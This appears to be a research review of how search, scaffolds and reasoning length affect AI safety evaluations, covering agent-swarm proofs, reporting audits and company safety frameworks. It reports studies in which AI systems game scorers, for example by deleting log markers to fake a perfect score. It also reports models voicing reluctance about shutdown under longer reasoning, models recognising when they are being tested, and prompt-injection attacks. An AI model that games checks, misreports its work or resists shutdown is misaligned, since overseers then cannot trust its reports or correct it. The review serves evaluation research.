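The ReAct runs were especially unlike real agents. The scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs. In the rest, the model just answered a differently worded prompt. The small average effect is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that a web-browsing or coding agent is as safe as the model alone.

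Other work suggests that scaffolds matter more when a model can act. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues that tested agents on 750 tasks in a physical environment and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

The study also took one answer per question and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so it doesn't estimate the rare failures that appear when someone repeats a request many times. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points and makes the small effects of the other two scaffolds statistically insignificant.

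### Longer reasoning and harmful requests

A user can also search without a scaffold by having the model reason for longer before it answers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps first, and the user can often set the maximum number of tokens for these steps.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 reasoning models on harmful requests. The results are more mixed than Gringras suggests in citing the paper as showing that longer reasoning lowers safety. Unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but this could be because a refusal takes fewer words than a set of instructions. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning was also less safe than the Llama model it started from, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so that comparison doesn't measure the effect of search.

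In the most relevant experiment, Jiang and colleagues held the weights of six open models fixed and varied how long the models reasoned. DeepSeek had trained these models on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. For the longest setting, the researchers kept each model reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated safe, averaged over the six models. The requests in the right-hand column were written to get around refusals.

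| Reasoning before the answer | StrongREJECT requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| One short remark | 94% | 79% |
| Default length | 42% | 54% |
| Forced to continue | 62% | 59% |

Safety did not fall steadily as reasoning got longer. Switching reasoning off gave by far the safest results, but forcing the models to reason for longer than usual was also safer than the default. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain gives a model more chances to detect that its reasoning is leading to an unsafe answer.

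Part of the advantage of having no reasoning comes from the grading, because the judge assessed the reasoning and the final answer together. When Jiang and colleagues graded them separately on the StrongREJECT requests, 22% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and these would count as safe in a product that hides the reasoning. Another 35% had both unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer, so they would still be unsafe with the reasoning hidden.

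### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

Researchers at OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while an attacker tried to make them break a rule. In one task, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. The attacker wanted one particular output in such tasks, so it was easy to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

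As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never, even though the models had no special training against them. In some settings, however, a little more reasoning first made an attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make the model safer on harmful requests when the rules were open to interpretation. Attackers could still word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, for whom more time makes a clear law easier to apply but does not make an ambiguous law clearer. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, who tested only harmful requests.

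Two later papers found that the benefit depends on certain conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A plausible reason, based on the at-least-once formula, is that a longer chain gives unsafe text more places to appear, and a test that grades only final answers would miss that text.

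The other reply, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), reports that extra computation added more robustness to models that were already robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the pattern. It proposes that a model can use extra reasoning to follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input resembles something in its training data. Light fine-tuning on attacked data should then make later reasoning more effective. If this is right, results from OpenAI's models may not carry over to weakly protected open models, even with the same token budget.

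### Longer reasoning and statements about self-preservation

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested models without an attacker. They asked for different amounts of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens for some models, and compared the answers. One set of questions was about how the model felt about being shut down or replaced.

Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness to be turned off in 60% of answers without extended reasoning, but in only 47% with the largest reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about being shut down. With a small reasoning budget, it acknowledged a preference for continuing, mostly in practical terms. With the largest budget, it often described reluctance to stop, while questioning whether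 that reluctance was real.

The result is a reason to test more than one reasoning length, but it is weak evidence for a general trend. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety-related tasks and chose this one for closer analysis because its trend was clear. Most of the others showed flat or noisy results, and the researchers describe the effect as specific to particular models and tasks. The questions also record only what a model writes about being shut down, and an agent may comply with a shutdown after expressing reluctance or resist one after denying it.

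Longer reasoning can also make answers less accurate. When Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematics to simple counting questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the largest reasoning budget gives the best or safest result.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

Developers can also search for safer scaffolds. Rosser and Foerster did this for multi-agent scaffolds with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps those that score best. Gringras reports that the search improved safety by 79.4%. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a score of 50% to about 90%, but a score of 10% to only about 18%.

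As with best-of-n, the effect on safety depends on who chooses the score, so the same method could also find a scaffold that makes a frozen model less safe.

A higher score may also reflect a change in the test. Gringras's comparison of formats suggests that a scaffold could raise a BBQ score from 94% to 99% just by removing the answer options and having a judge grade the open-ended answers. An evolutionary search might well find such a shortcut, since the score it optimizes doesn't separate a safer system from an easier question. Developers can guard against this by testing the winning scaffold in more than one format and scoring harmful and harmless requests separately.

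## Case reports of large searches in use

Developers have also run far larger searches than most controlled experiments use, to solve problems rather than measure models. The best-documented ones are in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm the result. Where the scorer was weaker, some searches produced outputs that scored well without doing the task.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

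The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, asks whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. The search went as follows:

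1. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
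4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to other groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a version in Lean, a language for proofs so explicit that a program can check them.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or 13 million each on average. That is 13,000 times AISI's cap for a FrontierMath run, even though the cap also includes the tokens a model reads. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens written on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives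 told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Lean confirmed the finished proof, but OpenAI says the Lean work came after the discovery. People helped choose which partial results to pursue. Quanta Magazine likewise says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

The model was also still in training, not frozen, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort. Some of the success may therefore come from the extra training. Nobody outside OpenAI could use either version. Two mathematicians working on related problems had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use helped to improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

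### Fermat's Last Theorem: dozens of agents for 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete version of the proof in Lean, using about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the result, which contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

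The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so this case is evidence of how much detailed work a search can finish, but little evidence of whether it can produce new ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He also called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in comments to Anthropic.

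The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to the Prove2Me scaffold, which DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps every statement in one shared structure. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents can look up which of these are ready to prove. Lean then checks each proof separately, taking the easier statements as given. The switch was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic does not report that everything else stayed the same.

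Here the proof checker guided the search throughout. Lean can reject an invalid proof, but an agent could still spend days trying to prove a false statement, so agents also reviewed one another's statements. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

Because Prove2Me checks proofs one at a time, Anthropic later recompiled everything as a single project outside the platform. A separate tool confirmed that the proved theorem was the intended one, and an independently written proof checker accepted the whole proof.

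Proof checkers can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that two ways of evaluating the same expression in Lean gave different answers, a contradiction from which Lean would accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. The flaw was in Lean's "native" evaluation, which relies on an extra axiom, so Anthropic's check that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms should have caught any use of it.

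People wrote only one line of Lean code, the statement of the goal. They occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one major theorem soon. The model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the search with it. But the proof is public, and anyone with enough computing power can check it.

### A repeat with 1,000 agents

Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a second run, which they call a toy experiment, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. It used 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2, with general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me and no researcher giving directions. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The resulting proof was one seventh as long as the first run's proof.

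| | Navier–Stokes | Fermat, first run | Fermat, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Human direction | chose the target and passed ideas between groups | occasional priorities | milestones and lemmas supplied at the start |
| Model | unreleased, replaced during the effort | unreleased | early version of a model released later |

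The larger team is only one possible reason for the faster result. The repeat also used a newer model, and its agents started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they required and 47 lemmas from the first run. The original task had included finding a workable set of intermediate steps.

The average agent in the repeat wrote only about 2 million tokens. The search was large because a thousand agents could build on one another's results. An evaluation of a single agent with a large budget does not measure this. The at-least-once formula doesn't describe it either, because it assumes independent attempts.

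When about 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The same model might behave differently without these controls.

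*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of teams and single agents on 12 tasks in two practical settings. The teams were more effective but behaved less ethically, even though developers train the individual models to follow ethical rules. A safety test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave. The study does not establish that 1,000 agents behave worse than 100, because it compared teams with individuals.

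Studying the effect of size directly requires changing the number of agents while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with swarms that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and also varied the model generation and the instructions. It found that coordination was much harder when agents depended on one another's work. The first attempts at Fermat had failed in the same way.

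### Searches that customers can afford

Large searches no longer require access to an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, which is available to all users, at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the 2 billion output tokens of the Fermat repeat would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of input tokens.

Smaller searches have also produced substantial results. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to produce a compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. In another project, Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me and three personal subscriptions to formalise a theorem about writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes in three days.

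### Searches that exploited their scorers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) searches for better scaffolds around a frozen model. The model proposes changes to its scaffold's code, the system tests each new version on programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive from which later changes can start. This raised the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a selection of SWE-bench tasks from 20% to 50%. Anthropic had reported 49% for the same model with its own scaffold, so the automated search started from a weak scaffold and reached roughly the level that Anthropic's engineers had reached by hand.

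In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they had not. The scorer detected these false claims by looking for markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers could see this because they had recorded each change to the code.

The AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, searched for faster programs for graphics processors. In February 2025 Sakana announced that some of the programs it found ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside users then found that some of the reported gains were not real. In its correction, Sakana explained that a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some programs avoid the check for correct results. The company said it had tightened the evaluation and would revise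 its claims.

Mathematical scorers can have loopholes even when nobody can tamper with them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and a scorer determines which versions are kept. If a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer checks it at only 1,000 points, the search may find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. The researchers had to design stricter scorers to prevent such solutions.

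A scorer can therefore fail because of a flaw in the measuring program as well as a misjudged rating, and a person may have to inspect the winning output to notice the failure.

### Successes without a control run

One successful search is enough to refute an inability argument about the same model, but it does not show how much of the search was necessary. OpenAI does not report a run in which 100 agents with the same model and guidance worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, so there is no way to calculate what the other 9,900 contributed. Darwin Gödel Machine is an exception because it also reports runs without the archive or without self-modification, which did worse.

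Developers are also more likely to publish searches that succeed. Suppose a company tries 50 hard problems and has an independent 4% chance of solving each. It has an 87% chance of at least one success to announce, and readers who see only the announcement may greatly overestimate how often such searches work. OpenAI's totals provide part of the missing information by showing that 57% of the output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports the Euler solution among these but no results for the other Millennium problems, and it cut those attempts short, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the totals.

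### Incident counts without a number of runs

Reports of harmful behaviour have a similar gap. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of incidents in which their agents acted in unintended ways. Calculating a rate from a count of incidents also requires the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred and been noticed.

Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents. If they came from 10,000 runs, the rate is 1 in 500, and a customer who launches 1,000 similar runs has an 86% chance of at least one incident. If the same 20 incidents came from 10 million runs, the rate is 1 in 500,000, and the customer's chance is about 0.2%.

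The developer also has to say what counts as a run. A single incident in the Navier–Stokes effort could be reported as one per search, one per 10,000 agents or one per 2.7 million messages. The per-message figure could make the incident look negligible, but someone planning another search of that size would find the per-search figure most useful.

The count also depends on how well a developer detects incidents. A developer whose monitors catch 90% of incidents will report more than one whose monitors catch 10%, even if their agents behave identically. A monthly increase could mean worse behaviour, heavier use or better monitoring. To tell these apart, a developer would have to publish how many runs it monitored, over what period, and an estimate of how many incidents its monitors miss. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment reported misbehaviour per 100,000 responses, which shows that a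 developer can measure rates at least for ordinary chat.

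## Surveys of papers, company frameworks and rules

Developers who announce a successful search seldom say how many other searches failed. Similarly, most published evaluations omit some of the settings that search changes. *Frontier Lag* measured how common these omissions are in academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026.

The audit searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for terms such as "large language model", "GPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 papers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. It also recorded the models tested and the settings stated in each paper. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the results. Readable full text was available for only 4,766 of the 18,574 papers, about a quarter.

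### How far papers lag behind the best models

For each paper, the audit compares the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time. It measures strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so that gap is roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by about four points a year.

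The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the full texts give a date. For the rest, the audit assumes that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if testing happened on the day of publication and 3.83 points if it happened a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model that is on the index, the gap is 3.52 points, or less than four months of progress, though researchers who record dates may be more likely to use recent models.

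The audit also treats "ChatGPT" without a version number as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Choosing the version by date instead lowers the median gap to about 9 points. Papers lag under all these assumptions, but the typical lag could be anywhere from three to fourteen months.

### Which settings papers state

Unreported settings matter more than the lag to someone assessing one frozen model. The table shows how often papers report each setting in their full text, counting only papers to which the setting applies.

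| Setting | Share of papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

*Frontier Lag* also describes reporting of scaffolds as rare. The reasoning setting is stated in 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts. The full-text figure is a fairer measure because abstracts are short. The share of papers that state every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

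Failing to report the reasoning setting can hide a large effect. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, turning reasoning on cut the share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests by more than half.

The audit did not record the token budget, the number of attempts or the scorer, so a paper could report every setting the audit checked without saying whether its score was pass@1 or pass@100. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which *Frontier Lag* cites, covered a more closely related detail, the randomness of the model's outputs. Of 159 medical papers in leading journals, only 15.1% reported on it, while 96.9% gave the model's version.

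An estimated 52.5% of abstracts also state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A policymaker who reads that "AI" failed at a task may not realise that the result came from one model, perhaps with no tools and a single attempt.

The audit does not establish how much better the models would have done with other settings. It illustrates the possible effect with SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from related experiments, and the calculation assumes all nine effects are independent.

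The audit proposes a 13-item checklist to improve reporting. The core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on, which would take about two sentences to report. Sampling is an item outside this core, so readers would learn much less about search from a paper that met only the core than from a capability curve of the kind AISI plots.

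### How company frameworks treat later improvements

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

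One criterion directly concerns improvements made after training, including search. To meet it, a company must either explain how its capability tests account for such improvements, or state a safety margin for those that come after the test and justify its size. Under the criterion, the margin should reflect the type of model, because users of reasoning models can often get more capability by spending more on inference.

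Two related criteria are whether a company's elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers could do, and whether the company commits to repeating its tests regularly.

| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Regular retesting | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
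| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining two companies, xAI and Cohere, scored zero on all three.

OpenAI had the highest score for elicitation and none for retesting. Thorough elicitation makes a test more accurate when it is run, but it cannot include a scaffold invented six months later. Naver had the opposite pattern. It promised to retest every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, but its framework did not show that the tests would match what attackers could do. A weak test would miss much of the same capability each time it was repeated.

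Microsoft and Anthropic earned the two highest scores for later improvements, both 50%. Microsoft promised to test its models again at least twice a year to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and Anthropic takes widely accessible enhancements into account. Neither earned its score by stating the size of a margin. By contrast, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has a buffer that covers one year.

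The overall scores barely reflect how companies account for search. The criterion on later improvements counts for about 0.75% of the total under Stelling and colleagues' weights, so a company could ignore such improvements entirely and lose less than one percentage point.

Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards. Their example of such a standard is that attempts to get around the safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. Even that standard would need to specify the number of attempts, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

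These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework promises. According to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks, and its public reports contained limited evidence that it did so. Special training changes the weights, so it is not search, but a promise about token budgets would be just as hard for outsiders to check without detailed reports.

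### Numbers in the companies' thresholds

The rating covers an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Under that version, Anthropic's test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This wording allows for expected improvements but gives no figure for them. It also leaves out private methods, such as a scaffold that a well-funded group builds for its own use.

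The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes, for each capability threshold, the argument that a developer should be able to make for safety. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The thresholds don't specify a token budget or number of attempts. Anthropic plans to publish detailed assessments of its models in separate Risk Reports and aims to have outside experts review them.

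Two of the thresholds nevertheless give some indication of how much search to consider. One concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. In AISI's hacking tests, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so $1 million would buy about 100,000 such runs. An evaluation with a handful of attempts therefore covers very little of the search such a team could afford. However, the team would gain less from the extra runs than a hacker would, because it could not quickly check whether a weapon design works.

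The other threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those staff cost. This limits how much search can be used by capping what it costs. A system that needed a thousand attempts at every task would still count if the total stayed within the limit. As computation gets cheaper, a frozen model that once fell short could cross the threshold.

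Stelling and colleagues found a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself in OpenAI's framework. The threshold is an advance as large as a new generation of models, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. This defines the outcome that worries OpenAI, but an evaluator would still have to decide how much computation to allow when testing for it.

Meta notes in its framework that financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse over time, which is particularly true of search. Google DeepMind says it considers information beyond tests of the model itself. Most other companies track only what their models can do, not outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation.

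### What the law can enforce

Governments increasingly rely on these frameworks. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

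A rule that requires a company to follow its own framework can enforce only what the framework contains. If a developer promises to retest every six months, a regulator can check whether it did. But if the developer promises only to use appropriate elicitation, tests with 1 million and 50 million tokens per task might both comply. Many frameworks use similarly vague phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for major decisions.

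### Limits on outside testers

Independent evaluators could make some of the missing measurements, but they often lack the time and access for large searches. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Several groups often shared a single connection with a usage cap, so they reached the cap before they could finish large evaluations.

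For example, suppose a group testing search may use 1 million tokens a minute for five days. That is 7.2 billion tokens, enough for 144 runs of 50 million tokens each. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, the size of the one AISI used, this allows two runs per task. Three weeks would allow eight. To fit five runs per task into five days, the group would have to cut the budget per run to about 20 million tokens. Its report would then understate what users could achieve with larger budgets after release, even if the group made no mistakes.

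Better tests are also becoming more expensive to build. One company told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would have to bid against foreign governments. Easier benchmarks are less useful because many leading models already score highly on them, leaving little room for a larger inference budget to improve the results.

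Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing windows were short and access was limited because developers choose whether to admit outside testers, who therefore have to "stay on their good side". This gives testers a reason not to press for more time or larger budgets, and perhaps not to criticise a developer for refusing.

Chan also pointed out that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Larger budgets would not solve this. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may do so on every attempt, and 1,000 clean runs would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

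Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage inside the developer's systems at that stage. Earlier access would also give testers more time for long runs, but because the model would be unfinished, they would have to repeat at least some of those runs on the final weights.

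### Limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing and limiting AI systems with a measure that does not depend on the choice of task, scaffold or budget. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

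Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An evaluator gives the model an existing text of T tokens and notes the probability p_t that it assigned to each token before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

The expression inside the brackets is called the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The proposal applies to base models, which have completed only pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

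A limit on perplexity would not limit search. The model generates nothing when perplexity is measured, so a frozen model's perplexity is the same regardless of the number of samples, the scorer, the token budget or the scaffold. Measuring perplexity would not reveal the longer time horizons that AISI found when it raised the token budget for hacking tasks.

A limit could still make search require more attempts. Suppose a model under the limit solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, while a better model solves it once in 100. A user with a perfect scorer can make up the difference with ten times as many attempts. The chance of success is 63% with either 1,000 attempts from the limited model or 100 from the better one.

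A perplexity limit has more effect when the scorer is imperfect. If the scorer accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 34% of the better model's accepted answers are correct, compared with 5% of the limited model's, and extra attempts do not change these shares. The limit would therefore restrict work in which mistakes are hard to detect more than mathematics and programming, where checking is often reliable.

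Pachocki argues that other methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, perplexity measures the main source of a model's ability, and search affects how much of that ability users get. The experiments on search fit this view, but they also show that how much users get can vary greatly with the same weights.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so developers under such a limit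 could keep improving their models in that stage. The limit would also leave search open, because a developer that cannot lower its loss any further has more reason to spend money on longer runs and better scaffolds.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models released at different times to roughly estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov estimated that when the base model's perplexity stayed the same, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

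The 52% combines the effects of later training and longer reasoning, so it does not measure the contribution of search alone. It also comes from a period without a limit. If there were a limit, companies would probably move money and staff into the methods it still allowed, and progress at a fixed perplexity could speed up. Ivanov gives this as one reason to doubt that the result would carry over.

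As Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal, developers would not cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would use "loss and other measurements", so they would not rely on perplexity alone. The other measurements could include scores from tests with a stated amount of search, which would cover some of what perplexity misses.

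## What a safety case can assume about search after release

A developer preparing a safety case tests a model for a few weeks, with a limited budget and the scaffolds available at the time. Other people then use the model for months or years. If they search harder than the developer did, they may get results that never appeared in the tests, so the developer has to make an assumption about what they could get. This assumption matters most when the developer argues that the model cannot do a certain harmful thing, or that safeguards will stop anyone who tries to use it that way.

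### "The model cannot do this"

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this argument for hacking. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer identifies the least demanding ways in which the model could add to cyber risk. One example is a technical non-expert who uses it to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. For each of these, the developer chooses test tasks that need the same skills, such as capture-the-flag tasks.
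3. The developer runs the model on the tasks, alone or with people helping it.
4. If the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker, the developer concludes that this route poses no unacceptable risk.

The safety case's conclusion requires the tasks and the test conditions to represent the real world. Search undermines the assumption about conditions, because a non-expert who uses ten times the tested budget is working under different ones. AISI's hacking results suggest that the difference can be large.

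To restore the argument, the developer needs results at a budget the attacker could realistically afford, and some evidence of how much the attacker could gain from better methods. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR proposed a way to get that evidence. Evaluators do some basic tuning, then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. If an agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unspent, the evaluators fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, they try to improve it on practice tasks but still count any failures in the final test. Some failures fall in between, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. A larger budget alone might remove that failure.

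The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that any safety margin they included is large enough. METR suggests checking this by having another team try to do better, and by later comparing the projection with what the model achieves. It calls its recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

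The declaration does not require evaluators to rule out that one of 100 untried strategies would bring a large gain. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. The users of a popular model will probably try that many strategies between them, even if a single outside team never does.

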